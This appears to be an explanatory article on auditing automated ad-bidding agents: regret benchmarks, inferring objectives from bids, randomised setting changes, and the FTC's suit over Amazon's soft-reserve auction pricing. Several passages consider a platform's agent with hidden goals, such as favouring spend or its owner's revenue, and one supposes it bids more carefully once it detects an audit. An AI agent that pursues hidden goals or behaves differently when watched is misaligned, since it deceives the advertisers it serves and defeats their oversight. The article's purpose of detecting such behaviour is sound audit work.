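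Totals are more informative when the advertiser has them for more than one target. If raising the target cost per conversion from $6 to $8 increases conversions from 120 to 180 and spend from $720 to $1,440, the extra 60 conversions cost $12 each, and the advertiser should return to the $6 target. Google's simulators estimate how many conversions a campaign might have received with a different budget or target, according to its *Finding success with Smart Bidding*. These estimates are useful for planning but weaker as audit evidence, because they come from the company whose agent is being audited.

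The four prices are invented, but the same thing happens with real auction records. *HOB* (2025) replays a sample of logged auctions, covering tens of millions of ad requests, with seven bidding methods. In the campaigns with a return target of 3.0, all seven achieved a return of 3.0, so an advertiser looking only at the return would have rated them the same. Yet the best method bought 17% more predicted sales value than the simplest, which bid a uniform multiple of value.

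### Measuring the distance from the best result

To tell these agents apart, an auditor has to measure regret, which here means how many fewer conversions an agent got than the best fixed bidding rule in hindsight would have. In the $1,200 example, the agent that bought the $8 and $12 groups has a regret of 40 conversions, a quarter of the best result.

In principle, the calculation is easy once the campaign is over. The auditor makes the same cheapest-first selection as the agent, but knows every price. Chiappa and Wang (2024), in *Auto-bidding in real-time auctions via Oracle Imitation Learning*, prove that one constant multiplier would have won exactly that selection. Where a page has several ad slots, an agent can do slightly better by varying its multiplier, because a cheap lower slot is sometimes a better buy than the top one. In their simulations, this raised conversions from 627 to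 650.

Getting the data is the hard part. As *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) sets out the problem, the calculation needs, for every auction, the value of winning, whether each possible bid would have won, and what it would have cost. The agent sees only a description of the opportunity before bidding, and afterwards learns whether it won and what it paid. It may learn the value later. So even a complete log of the agent's own bids is not enough unless it includes the price to beat in the auctions it lost.

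The value of a lost auction is a harder problem, because nobody saw the ad and so nobody could respond to it. HOB's solution is to assign values with the platform's own prediction model, which means that its 17% gain is a gain in predicted sales. The same difficulty affects any audit that borrows the platform's predictions. If the model overrates some kind of visitor, the agent and the benchmark will both overpay for that visitor, and the measured regret could be zero. (Economists also use regret in the opposite direction, to infer a bidder's values from its bids.)

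*Lightweight Auto-bidding based on Traffic Prediction in Live Advertising* (Yang and Jin, 2025) compares several bidding agents with the best possible result, which an agent could reach in practice only by knowing the future. The team, at Alibaba, used public auction data in which the predicted values and prices are known. When the budget was the only constraint, a controller that reacted to the last few minutes of results spent 99.9% of the budget and got 64% of the maximum possible conversions. A reinforcement-learning agent spent only 75% of the budget and got 74% of the conversions. The team's own agent, BiCB, which forecasts traffic for the rest of the day, spent 99% and got 80%.

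Compliance was an even worse guide to quality when limits on the cost per click were added. Fixed manual bids never broke the limits but achieved only 56% of the optimum. An agent that reused the best settings from earlier days achieved 76%, but broke the limits in 35% of campaigns. Unspent money wasn't a sign of poor bidding either, since even the hindsight optimum left 27% of the budget unused.

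Chiappa and Wang found a similar pattern in a simulator built on data from the same source. One standard agent beat its cost target by about 9% and would have looked efficient. But it left almost half of its budget unspent, so it won only 338 conversions on average, against 627 for the benchmark.

These simulated gaps probably overstate what an advertiser could recover. In Yang and Jin's offline tests, BiCB won at least 24% more conversions than the older controller. When Alibaba ran the two against each other for four days on 263 live campaigns, BiCB raised sales value by 4.3% at slightly lower cost. Although the two tests measure different things, an advertiser shouldn't use a simulator's regret figure unadjusted in a refund claim.

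Hourly totals can also mislead, because smooth spending can be a sign of worse bidding. In one live campaign that Yang and Jin plot, the older controller spent the budget evenly through the day, which looks orderly in a report, but its bidding parameters swung up and down. BiCB kept its parameters steady and spent more in the evening, when the same money bought more.

### A market that publishes its prices

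Owners of grid batteries have a similar problem. They let software or a trading firm decide when to buy and sell power, and they want to know if it did well. But the electricity market publishes prices, so anyone can work out afterwards what the battery would have earned with perfect foresight.

The research firm Modo Energy compares the revenue of batteries on the Texas grid, run by ERCOT, with an ideal benchmark. It divides a battery's revenue by the gap between each day's highest and lowest prices at the battery's connection point, counting as many hours as the battery can store. Over the 12 months to August 2026, batteries earned 52.0% of this benchmark at real-time prices and 65.6% at day-ahead prices, according to Modo Energy's *ERCOT BESS capture rates* (2026). Owners can also compare a battery with its peers. Among batteries that operated all year, one at the 75th percentile captured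 62.2% of the real-time benchmark, and one at the 99th captured 75.6%.

August 2026 shows why the benchmark is useful. Revenue for the average battery rose 83% from July, but the available opportunity nearly doubled, so the share that batteries captured fell from about 54% to 50%. An operator could easily have presented the revenue increase alone as a success. Half of that month's opportunity came on just five days, and day-ahead prices had not reflected it.

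A low score doesn't prove bad bidding. Modo Energy (2025) notes that no battery could reach 100% from real-time trading alone, because that would take perfect foresight and a guarantee that the grid will use the battery when its operator wants to sell. Batteries can still score above 100% with income from other services or from trading between the two markets, which helped 24 of 227 batteries beat the day-ahead benchmark in 2025, according to Modo Energy's *ERCOT* (2026). The size of the gap also depends on how predictable prices are. Figures in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) imply that a simple regression forecast lost only about 5% of the perfect-foresight profit in a test on Indian exchange prices.

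Outside researchers can make the comparison too. *Comparative Withholding Behavior Analysis of Historical Energy Storage Bids in California* (2025) uses past market prices to work out the best bids and compares them with the bids that batteries actually made. It assumes that different bids wouldn't have moved prices, just as Chiappa and Wang assume that rival bidders wouldn't have reacted. These assumptions are reasonable for one small battery or advertiser, but much less so for an agent that handles a large part of the market.

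An advertiser would need much more than published prices to copy this. A megawatt-hour at a given place and time is worth the same to every seller, and a battery's owner can look up its price whether or not the battery sold any power. An ad view is worth different amounts to different advertisers, and an advertiser usually doesn't learn the price or the value of the views it didn't win.

### Chance, delay and unstable markets

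Comparing average cost per conversion with the target is an imprecise check when conversions are few. If conversions arrive independently, a count of 120 has a standard deviation of about 11 (the square root of 120) and a 95% margin of error of about 21, or 18%. A campaign that spent $1,200 on 120 conversions averaged $10 each, which is consistent with an underlying cost anywhere from about $8.50 to $12.20. To detect a 5% overshoot, the advertiser would need roughly 1,500 conversions, which takes more than a year at 120 a month. Checking a return target takes even more data, because the size of orders varies as well as their number.

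An agent that corrects its bids after good and bad weeks can hold the reported average closer to the target than these margins suggest. A close average shows that the correction works, but it gives little evidence of whether the agent is buying the right things.

Late conversions make an agent's average cost per conversion look too high. Suppose a campaign has a target of $10 per conversion and spends $300 a week on clicks that lead to 30 conversions, each arriving a week after the click. After four weeks the report shows $1,200 of spending and 90 conversions, an average of $13.33, even though the agent is exactly on target. Google warns in *Tips on measuring Smart Bidding performance* that the delay can run to weeks. It recommends leaving out the most recent days and waiting for one or two full conversion cycles after changing a target. Google's bid strategy report lists the typical delay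 and the average target over the period. If the advertiser changed the target partway through, that average target is the right figure for comparison.

Google also tells advertisers not to look at "trailing, dependent metrics" such as cost per click. This is fair advice for someone who only wants to know whether the agent met its target, but bad advice for an auditor, because cost per click was the metric that rose at the British homeware retailer after Google's August change.

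When the average cost per conversion misses the target, the totals don't show why. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* says that the agent "will try" to keep the average equal to the target, but that the result depends on things outside Google's control, such as changes to the advertiser's website or more competition in the auctions. Such changes often do affect the result, but the totals would look the same if the agent had bid badly.

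Competing agents can also make bids unstable without any outside cause, and the average cost may not reveal it. In the simple feedback rule that Paes Leme and colleagues analyse, the slack $U$ (the value of the conversions at the target price minus what the agent paid) is the rate of change of the multiplier $m$. Over a period of length $D$, the average slack is therefore

$$\frac{1}{D}\int_0^D U\,dt = \frac{m(D)-m(0)}{D}.$$

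If an agent's multiplier stays bounded, the gap between its average result and its target shrinks as the period gets longer, whether the multiplier settles, cycles or never repeats. An agent can therefore bid erratically for months and still deliver an average close to its target.

Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, prove that such agents can be chaotic in the mathematical sense, so that a tiny difference at the start grows exponentially. They construct a market in which the agents imitate, as closely as desired, an electronic circuit well known for chaos. If agents adjust their bids in separate steps, as real ones do, two agents and two items are enough, provided the steps are large. (The earlier proof that two agents always settle down assumed continuous adjustment.)

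Nobody has shown that a real ad market behaves like this. The first result needs a carefully built market, and an engineer can make the steps smaller. But the possibility matters to an auditor who tests an agent by running two identical campaigns, because the two could diverge even if nobody has tampered with either. The auditor first needs to know how much identical campaigns normally differ.

### When an advertiser gains by misreporting its target

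All these checks compare results with the limit the advertiser entered, which may not be its real limit. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) shows that an advertiser that wants as many conversions as possible can sometimes get more by understating its budget or target. Although the tighter limit restricts its own agent, rival agents respond to the change in ways that can benefit the advertiser.

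In their example, two advertisers compete in second-price auctions for four ad opportunities, which they value as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser A | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Advertiser B | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

A has a budget of 20 and B has 49. If both report honestly, the agents can settle at multipliers of 0.7 for A and 0.91 for B. A then wins the first two opportunities, which are worth 42.1 to it, and pays 19.11. B wins the other two and pays 35.

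If A instead reports a budget of 10, half its actual budget, the agents can settle with A's multiplier at 1 and B's at about 0.22. B would now have to pay 50 to win both the third and fourth opportunities, which is just over its budget, so it wins only the fourth. B's lower bids also make the other three cheap. A wins all three, worth 72.1, for 10, so it wins more than before and pays about half as much.

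Alimohammadi and colleagues construct a similar case for cost targets and show that first-price auctions have the same weakness. An exception is a first-price auction in which each agent must use a single multiplier for all its bids, but advertisers might then gain by splitting a campaign into several. The incentive to misreport is weak when competition for every opportunity is intense.

The example depends on which stable outcome the agents reach. A could also have won the same three opportunities with an honest report if B's multiplier had settled at about 0.43. Alimohammadi and colleagues use a strict test, in which the worst outcome from honesty must be at least as good as the best outcome from any misreport. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, argue that an advertiser should compare the worst outcome of each report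 if it is risk-averse, or the best outcome of each if it is optimistic.

Liaw and Zhu prove that, by either comparison, an advertiser with a cost target in a second-price auction can't gain by reporting a lower one. If each agent has to use a single multiplier, as is usual, their proof covers only two advertisers. It doesn't cover budgets, so it doesn't rule out A's trick. Liaw and Zhu also leave out targets set above the true one, because those could break the advertiser's real limit. Where it applies, the result is reassuring for advertisers that want volume, who would otherwise have to guess how every rival's agent might respond.

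It doesn't help an advertiser that wants profit, because that advertiser still has a reason to enter a target below its break-even cost. In the market with four prices, its account would show a $6 target and a $6 average, but not the $10 break-even cost that an auditor needs to judge the profit.

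## Inferring an agent's objective from its bids and its responses to tests

An auditor who has the agent's individual bids can ask which goal would make them sensible. Economists have long used this approach to estimate how much bidders value an item, usually by assuming that each bidder already responds as well as possible to all the others. That assumption doesn't suit ad markets, where campaigns start and stop daily and competing agents' bids may never stabilise. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) makes the weaker assumption that the agent has low regret, where regret is the profit, rather than the conversions, lost compared with the best single bid.

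### From bids to a value

Let $v$ be what a click is worth to the advertiser. For any alternative bid $b'$, let $\Delta P(b')$ be the change in clicks per day if the agent had always bid $b'$, and $\Delta C(b')$ the change in daily cost. Switching would have raised profit by $v\,\Delta P(b') - \Delta C(b')$. If the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ a day, then

$$v \, \Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every alternative bid } b'.$$

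Comparing the agent's bid with a higher one, which would have won more clicks, gives an upper bound on $v$, and comparing it with a lower one gives a lower bound. The pairs of $v$ and $\varepsilon$ that satisfy every inequality form a convex set, and the range of possible values of $v$ widens as the auditor allows more regret.

Suppose a second-price market offers ten clicks a day in each ten-cent price band, from zero upwards. Three fixed bids would give these results:

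| Bid | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 80 | $32 |
| $1.00 | 100 | $50 |
| $1.20 | 120 | $72 |

One agent bids $1 every day. Bidding $1.20 would have bought 20 more clicks a day for another $22, so if the agent has no regret, a click is worth at most $1.10 to it. Bidding 80 cents would have saved $18 and lost 20 clicks, so a click is worth at least 90 cents. If the auditor allows regret of $1 a day, the range widens to between 85 cents and $1.15. Comparing the agent's bid with alternatives closer to $1 narrows the range.

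A more erratic agent bids 60 cents one day and $1.40 the next. It averages 100 clicks a day for $58, although a steady $1 bid would have bought 100 for $50. Its regret is therefore at least $8 a day whatever a click is worth, and it is exactly $8 only if a click is worth $1. So the method estimates the value of a click and also measures how badly the agent bid if profit was its goal.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of data from Bing. They chose nine accounts from one industry that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggests that software was setting them. In a typical account, bids averaged about 60% of the inferred value. Bidding below value can be sensible in Bing's auction, which sells several positions on a page and doesn't reward truthful bids. Almost 30% of an account's listings (an ad paired with a keyword) fitted the theory with practically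 no regret. Regret on the rest was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% of the best achievable profit.

Nekipelov and colleagues think the agents were still learning how to bid on many of those listings. That is plausible, but an agent pursuing something other than profit could produce the same pattern. The data didn't include the advertisers' actual values, so the researchers couldn't check their estimates against them.

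### When the agent isn't maximising profit

The inequality assumes that the agent maximises profit, but most automated campaigns are set to maximise volume within a limit. In the market above, an agent told to buy as many clicks as possible at an average of 50 cents would bid $1, because a $1 bid wins clicks at exactly that average. The method would return a value of $1 with zero regret. That figure is the most the agent will pay for any one click, the equivalent of $mT$ in the bid formula. It differs from the target and may also differ from what a click is worth to the advertiser. The auditor can check it against the figure the target implies, but can't tell from the bids alone whether the agent was maximising profit with clicks valued at $1 or volume at an average of 50 cents.

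Budgets cause a further problem, which *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos, 2017) describes in data from the US property site Zillow. If a campaign exhausts its budget at several bids, switching between them changes the number of ad views but not the cost. The condition becomes $v\,\Delta P(b') \le \varepsilon$, where $\Delta P$ is now the change in the number of views. If the agent already gets as many views as the budget allows, $\Delta P$ is never positive, so the condition holds however large $v$ is and the bids give no upper bound on $v$.

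The Zillow study is still useful because it audited a platform's own bidding advice. Zillow was testing auctions for ads that real-estate brokers had previously bought at negotiated prices. Brokers set their own bids, and a tool recommended the bid that would win the most views for their budget. At first, brokers followed the recommendations for less than half of their bid changes. Jalaly and colleagues inferred what views were worth to brokers in six active markets, then compared each broker's regret with what it would have been under the recommended bids. About 29% of brokers did better with their own bids, 21% did worse, and half did equally well, including those who simply followed the advice.

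This measure gives no sign that the tool favoured Zillow at the brokers' expense. Jalaly and colleagues go further and argue that Zillow should have made the recommended bid the default for everyone. The figures only weakly support this, since more brokers beat the recommendation than fell short of it. The comparison also tends to favour the brokers' own bids, because the method picks the value that makes those bids look best. And the researchers had to simulate the auctions because Zillow's system hadn't recorded why a broker missed a view.

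Like any measure of regret, this method needs data on what other bids would have won and cost. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) got this data from a Microsoft system that estimates clicks and prices at 12 multiples of each actual bid, from a tenth of the bid to five times the bid. An outside auditor would usually have to get these estimates from the platform.

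### Tests on bidders with known values

In an experiment, the researcher can assign the bidders' values and then check whether the method recovers them. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, had 120 people bid in groups of five, through 1,500 simulated ad auctions in 25 minutes. They assigned each person a value of between 21 and 45 coins per click. In an auction that rewards truthful bidding, the regret method had a typical error of 23%, the same as averaging each person's bids. In an auction like Bing's, its error was about 26%, compared with 29% and 31% for two methods that assume equilibrium.

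The errors were largest for people with low values. In the truthful auction, they were around 40% for the lowest value and 13% for the highest. People with low values kept overbidding, perhaps because bidding sensibly meant getting the worst ad positions, and the method therefore overestimated their values.

Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, reduced the error by taking a weighted average of all candidate values instead of the one with the lowest regret:

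$$\hat v = \frac{\sum_v v \, e^{-\lambda R(v)}}{\sum_v e^{-\lambda R(v)}} .$$

$R(v)$ is the regret the bidder would have had if its value were $v$, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weights fall as regret rises. The weighted average helps when regret rises faster on one side of the minimum than on the other. In one simple two-player game, regret was lowest at a payoff of 13, but rose steeply above 13 and gently below. The weighted average was 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10. In the auctions like Bing's, the weighted average reduced the typical error from 8.0 coins to 5.1. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) later tested methods based on well-documented human biases in such two-player games. These methods came close to the true payoff more often than the weighted average did, but also made more large errors.

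These results are about people, and software presumably doesn't overbid out of frustration. But it may make systematic errors of its own, which an auditor could look for by giving the agent a known goal in a simulator and checking what goal the method infers.

Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi (2023), in *Advancing Ad Auction Realism*, work in the other direction by simulating bidders that learn from their own results and adjusting the bidders' values until the simulated bids match the observed ones. Working at Amazon's advertising business, they first tested the method on invented values, then applied it to aggregate data from a shopping site. The method can handle pricing rules too complicated to solve on paper. But it recovers the spread of values across a market, not one agent's goal, and the auditor has to guess how the agents learn.

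*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) infers the payoffs of all participants together. One half of the algorithm adjusts the payoffs to make the observed behaviour look rational, while the other half searches for a change of strategy that would have earned a higher payoff. The method forecast Spanish electricity prices more accurately than a standard statistical model, but this doesn't prove that the inferred payoffs are the real ones.

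Goktas and colleagues assume that the participants have reached equilibrium. The researcher also has to specify what form the payoffs can take. Without that restriction, a payoff of zero for every outcome always fits, because every bid would then be equally good for the agent. Nekipelov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each dollar of cost lowers the agent's payoff by a dollar. An auditor can't assume this when the agent's owner also receives the dollar.

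### Why different objectives fit the same bids

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys it alongside a similar branch of economics and finds that both face the same basic difficulty, which is that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Even unlimited data can leave some changes to a reward undetectable, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ones.

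Doubling every reward is one such change. Another, called potential shaping, attaches a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ of the campaign and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. Over a whole campaign these additions sum to the same amount whatever the agent does. For instance, a developer could give an agent one point for every dollar it spends and, at the end, one point for every dollar left over. With no discounting, the total is always the size of the budget, so the agent has no extra reason to spend. An auditor who saw only the points for spending in the training code might easily reach the wrong conclusion.

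Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is often harmless, because all the rewards that fit may lead to the same result. Google Maps, for example, has used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to recommend better routes, and any account of travellers' preferences that produces good routes will do. An auditor has a harder task, because two objectives that produce the same purchases this month may produce different ones when the budget or the competition changes.

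Errors in the agent's predictions also make its objective harder to infer. Suppose an agent bids $10 per expected purchase, and 4% of clicks from its owner's video site lead to a purchase. It should bid 40 cents per click, but it bids 60. It may have overestimated the chance of a purchase at 6%, or it may have the right estimate and an instruction to raise bids on its owner's site by 50%. Both would produce the same bid records. If the agent kept bidding 60 cents after 10,000 clicks had led to purchases at a rate of 4%, a prediction error would become less plausible, because an agent that learns from results should have corrected it.

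The same problem affects the question advertisers probably care about most, which is whether the agent is trying to get them conversions or to spend their money. In the earlier market with ten conversions in each one-dollar price range, an agent that maximises conversions at a $5 target bids $10 and wins 100 conversions for $500. An agent that maximises spend subject to the same target does the same, because its spend can't average more than $5 per conversion, so it can spend the most only by winning as many conversions as possible.

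A budget of $320 can distinguish the two. The conversion maximiser lowers its bid to $8 and wins 80 conversions at an average of $4. For the spend maximiser, any purchases that use up the $320 and meet the target are equally good, so it could keep bidding $10, enter only 64% of the auctions, and win 64 conversions at an average of $5. A result well below 80 is therefore evidence against conversion maximisation, but a spend maximiser could also win 80.

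The two objectives conflict outright when purchases come in large blocks. If the agent has $15 and can buy either four conversions for $12 or three for $15, the conversion maximiser buys four and the spend maximiser buys three. Agents rarely face such a stark choice in real auctions.

The auditor also needs the current version of the stated objective. On a simple reading of Google's August 2026 change, a Google campaign limited by its budget should now deliver 64 conversions at $5, a result that would have been suspicious in July.

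Noti and Syrgkanis found signs of a second goal in real bids. They fitted a model of profit-seeking bidders who learn to two weeks of data from several thousand Bing advertisers, then added a preference for a certain level of visibility on the page. The extra term improved predictions for 68% of bidders and cut the median error from 9.3% to 7.8%. They tested the predictions on bids held out of the fitting, so adding a term would not automatically have improved them. An auditor might detect a platform's own preference in the same way, but only if they thought to include it in the model.

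### Changing the settings and comparing the response

Skalse and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that observing the agent in several different tasks reduces the ambiguity. A new budget or target is, in effect, a new task, and an advertiser can set one without any bid records. Noti and Syrgkanis offer some support for this approach. When market conditions stayed similar, models that only extrapolated past bids predicted new ones at least as well as the model of profit-seeking bidders. But when they trained the models on night-time bids and tested them on days with clearly higher bids, the profit-seeking model had an average error of 16.5%, against 19.1% for the best model that used only past bids.

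Before running a test, the advertiser should write down what the stated objective predicts. For an agent that maximises conversions, or their value, within the advertiser's limits, some useful predictions are:

| Change | Predicted response | Evidence against the stated objective |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a budget that the campaign isn't using up because its target is binding | None | Spend rises |
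| Raise the target of a campaign limited by its budget | None, except where the owner has said otherwise, as Google has | Average cost rises and conversions fall |
| Report a higher value for one product's sales | Bids rise most for that product | Bids rise elsewhere instead |
| Double all reported values and the return target | None | Spend or the mix of purchases changes |

The test that doubles everything works because it changes only the units. The agent has the same choices as before, and the best one is still the best. Now suppose the owner has added a preference for its own revenue, so that the agent maximises

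$$\sum_j (v_j + \mu p_j)\, x_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is now the predicted sales value and $\mu$ is the weight on what the advertiser pays. Doubling the values makes the payment term half as important by comparison, so the agent may buy different ads. The test wouldn't detect a revenue condition like the one in PlatformBid, which limits the agent's choices without adding anything to the quantity it maximises. It is also awkward to run, because the agent will have learned from sales recorded in the old units. The advertiser would need to restate those as well, or wait until the agent no longer relies on them.

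The advertiser should choose at random which campaigns to change, ideally after pairing campaigns of similar size and past results. If it raised targets only in the campaigns that were doing well, it could easily mistake their return to normal for an effect of the change. Ads, prices and web pages should stay the same in both groups. The groups should also cover different products or regions, because campaigns that compete in the same auctions affect each other. Leaving both groups alone for a few weeks first would show how far their results drift apart on their own.

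Few advertisers have enough data to detect small effects. If conversions arrive independently, detecting a 20% fall takes about 350 conversions in the unchanged group, and detecting a 10% fall takes about 1,500. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Differences between campaigns raise the requirement. If results vary by 30% from one campaign to the next for unrelated reasons, the advertiser needs about 35 campaigns in each group to detect a 20% effect, and about 140 to detect a 10% effect.

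Clicks are far more common than conversions, so a response will usually appear sooner in spend and the average price of a click than in conversions. Another way to learn more from a small number of campaigns is to switch each one between two settings in random order and compare its results under each. Advertisers can also use bid changes to test the price that an auction charges.

Switching works badly if the agent is slow to adapt. An agent that adjusts its multiplier through feedback approaches a new target gradually, so results from the first days mix the old behaviour with the new. If customers take three weeks to buy, Google's advice to wait one or two conversion cycles means the advertiser must wait three to six weeks before measuring each setting. The advertiser should set that period in advance, because it will be tempting to keep waiting until the results look right.

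In principle, the way an agent's behaviour changes as it learns is evidence of its objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) presents a method for inferring an agent's reward from these changes. But the method requires the observer to know the agent's learning rate and see every state and action, and an advertiser on a closed-loop platform can do neither.

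When a prediction fails, the agent may have a hidden goal or may simply be bad at bidding, and an advertiser without access to the model's internals may not be able to tell which. Repeating the test with a different setting can help. If spend in campaigns already at their target rises whenever the budget does, a preference for spending becomes a better explanation than random error.

The owner might also treat the tested campaigns differently. A platform sees every change of setting, and a test run through its own experiment tool would be especially easy to recognise. It could then bid more carefully in that account until the test ended. This can also happen by accident, because platforms constantly run their own experiments and may include a tested campaign in one.

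Advertisers can make a test harder to spot by using changes of ordinary size, staggering the dates and not telling their account manager. They can also repeat part of an announced test later without announcing it, and compare the results. An agency that manages hundreds of accounts can do this much more effectively than a single advertiser, because it has more campaigns to randomise and its test edits are harder to distinguish from routine ones.

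## Testing whether the auction charges what it announced

A bidding agent can choose good bids only if it has correct information about how the auction sets prices. In the invented market from the previous section, ten clicks a day are for sale in each ten-cent price band, from zero upwards. Suppose a click is worth $1 to an advertiser that wants profit. An agent that treats the auction as second-price will bid $1 for it.

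| What the seller actually charges | Daily profit from bidding $1 | Best bid | Daily profit from the best bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second price | $50 | $1.00 | $50 |
| The winner's own bid | $0 | $0.50 | $25 |
| The winner's own bid on a random 80% of clicks, the second price on the rest | $10 | $0.56 | $28 |

If the seller quietly charges winners their own bids, the agent's 100 clicks cost $100 instead of $50, leaving no profit. The agent should then have lowered its bid to 50 cents, which is known as bid shading. The opposite mistake, shading bids in a real second-price auction, costs less here. An agent that bids 50 cents earns $37.50 instead of $50 because it misses clicks it could have bought at a profit.

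An agent with a cost target corrects for part of the problem without knowing its cause. Suppose the target is an average of 50 cents a click. In the second-price auction, the agent bids $1 and buys 100 clicks. If the seller switches to charging winners their own bids, the agent lowers its bid until the average is back at 50 cents, and it then buys only 50 clicks. The report shows an agent on target both times. The advertiser sees only that volume has fallen, which could have many causes. (The seller also collects $25 instead of $50, which fits Mehta and Perlroth's argument that a target gives some protection against a seller that raises prices.)

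### The case against Amazon

On 31 August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued Amazon over the prices in its ad auctions. They allege that Amazon overcharged more than 1.2 million advertisers and took in over $20 billion by doing so, according to Axios' *FTC, 22 states sue Amazon over deceptive advertising practices* (2026). Because this is a consumer-protection case, it depends on what Amazon told advertisers, not on whether Amazon has a monopoly. In November the case was continuing and Amazon was disputing the claims, according to Digiday's *Amazon’s auction trial puts agentic advertising’s trust problem in focus*. The plaintiffs' account is therefore still an allegation, even where they quote Amazon's internal documents.

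The ads appear in Amazon's store, mostly next to search results. Amazon ranks them by a combination of the bid and the ad's relevance to the search. For years it told advertisers that the winner pays just enough to beat the next advertiser. Morton, in *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges*, reproduces an example from Amazon's training materials in which three sellers bid 75, 60 and 45 cents, and the highest bidder wins and pays about 61 cents.

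Both sides agree that Amazon also uses what it calls a soft reserve, its own estimate of what the placement is worth. The plaintiffs say that Amazon first runs the auction it described, works out the price, and then replaces that price if the soft reserve is higher. Let $b$ be the winner's bid, $g$ the price from the announced rule and $s$ the soft reserve. The advertiser then pays

$$p = \min\{\,b,\ \max(g, s)\,\}.$$

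In the training example, $b$ is 75 cents and $g$ is 61. The winner pays 70 cents if the soft reserve is 70, and its full bid of 75 if the soft reserve is 90. The plaintiffs call the difference between $p$ and $g$ a surcharge, a word they found in Amazon's documents.

An ordinary reserve of 90 cents would have shut out all three sellers and earned Amazon nothing, whereas a soft reserve of 90 cents still produces a sale at 75 cents. Amazon can therefore set a soft reserve very high without losing the sale, at least until advertisers notice and lower their bids. An internal document that Morton quotes says that reserve prices "don't change the allocation" of ads and that "advertisers must pay more for the same advertising".

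If the soft reserve is usually above the winning bid, the auction is a first-price auction in practice. The FTC alleges that Amazon charged advertisers using Sponsored Products, its main ad format, exactly their own bid on 30% to 40% of clicks in 2021, 70% in 2022 and about 80% in 2024. PPC Land reports two more figures from the complaint, 4% over five weeks in autumn 2020 and between 52% and 64% over five weeks in autumn 2023. The 2023 figure is lower than the 2022 figure, so either the rise wasn't steady or the figures don't all measure quite the same thing.

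These shares don't show how much extra anyone paid. A winner who bids 75 cents and would have owed 74 loses only a cent. The plaintiffs put the surcharges at up to 50% on ordinary days and up to 250% during major sales events, according to Digiday's report on details published by the FTC. An advertiser's average surcharge could be much smaller than these maximums.

### The alleged concealment

The plaintiffs allege that Amazon hid the change because it expected advertisers to shade their bids if they knew. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, an advertiser's chief executive asked the head of Amazon Ads in February 2024 whether a $5 bid would cost him $5 if his competitors were bidding between $1.50 and $2. The reply described the second-price rule, with an example in which a $2 bid beats a $1 bid and costs $1.01. The chief executive wrote back that he had therefore set a $5 bid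 on every keyword.

The plaintiffs also say Amazon raised its limits on surcharges around Prime Day, Black Friday and other busy periods, when advertisers would put higher prices down to demand. Advertisers sometimes noticed anyway. On 10 December 2021 the auction team effectively removed one of those limits, and within days more than twenty agencies and advertisers had complained. Some agencies said that prices for searches on brand names looked close to those in a first-price auction. Amazon prepared an answer that attributed the change to shopping patterns around Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

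In late 2024, after Amazon had learned of the FTC's investigation, a manufacturer asked for a detailed explanation of how the auction set prices. Six weeks later Amazon replied that the cost of a click would never exceed the bid and that it was unwilling to say more. According to the plaintiffs, Amazon's website first mentioned reserve pricing on 30 October 2025, on a single support page that didn't define the term.

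Amazon revised that page in March 2026 to say that the price may exceed the runner-up's bid. The revision still doesn't clearly disclose a soft reserve, because the same can happen in an auction that has no soft reserve but weights bids by relevance. Suppose the winner bids 75 cents with a relevance score of 0.8, and the runner-up bids 55 cents with a score of 1. Their ranking scores are 0.60 and 0.55. The winner needs to bid about 69 cents to stay ahead, so it pays 14 cents more than the runner-up's bid.

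### Amazon's reply

Amazon denies that it misled or harmed advertisers. It points out that since 2018 its campaign-building tool has described a bid as the maximum an advertiser could pay. That description is accurate, but it fits both first-price and second-price auctions, so it doesn't tell an advertiser how to bid. Amazon also argues that the outdated descriptions reached few people. Three of the training courses that the FTC cites had 1,849 enrolments in total. The plaintiffs cite sales presentations to large brands such as Sony and Samsung, and a developer guide that stayed online until July 2026.

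Amazon's better argument is that advertisers respond to what they pay and what they sell, whatever they have read about the auction. The agent with a 50-cent target responds this way. In one study Amazon cites, an advertiser stopped bidding on certain keywords and its competitors' average bids fell from $15.96 to $2.74. Amazon also says 80% of bid changes came within a day of an earlier change. But that is a share of changes rather than of advertisers, and a minority of accounts with automated tools could have made most of the changes.

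The plaintiffs have some evidence that advertisers don't adapt. According to Morton, Amazon tested a higher limit on surcharges in 2023, saw no significant change in advertisers' bids or budgets, and made the higher limit permanent. Advertisers who respond quickly to outcomes should have reacted, unless the increase was too small for them to care about. Adapting also recovers only part of the loss, since an advertiser in the table above that adapts perfectly to the 80% rule still earns $28 a day, not $50.

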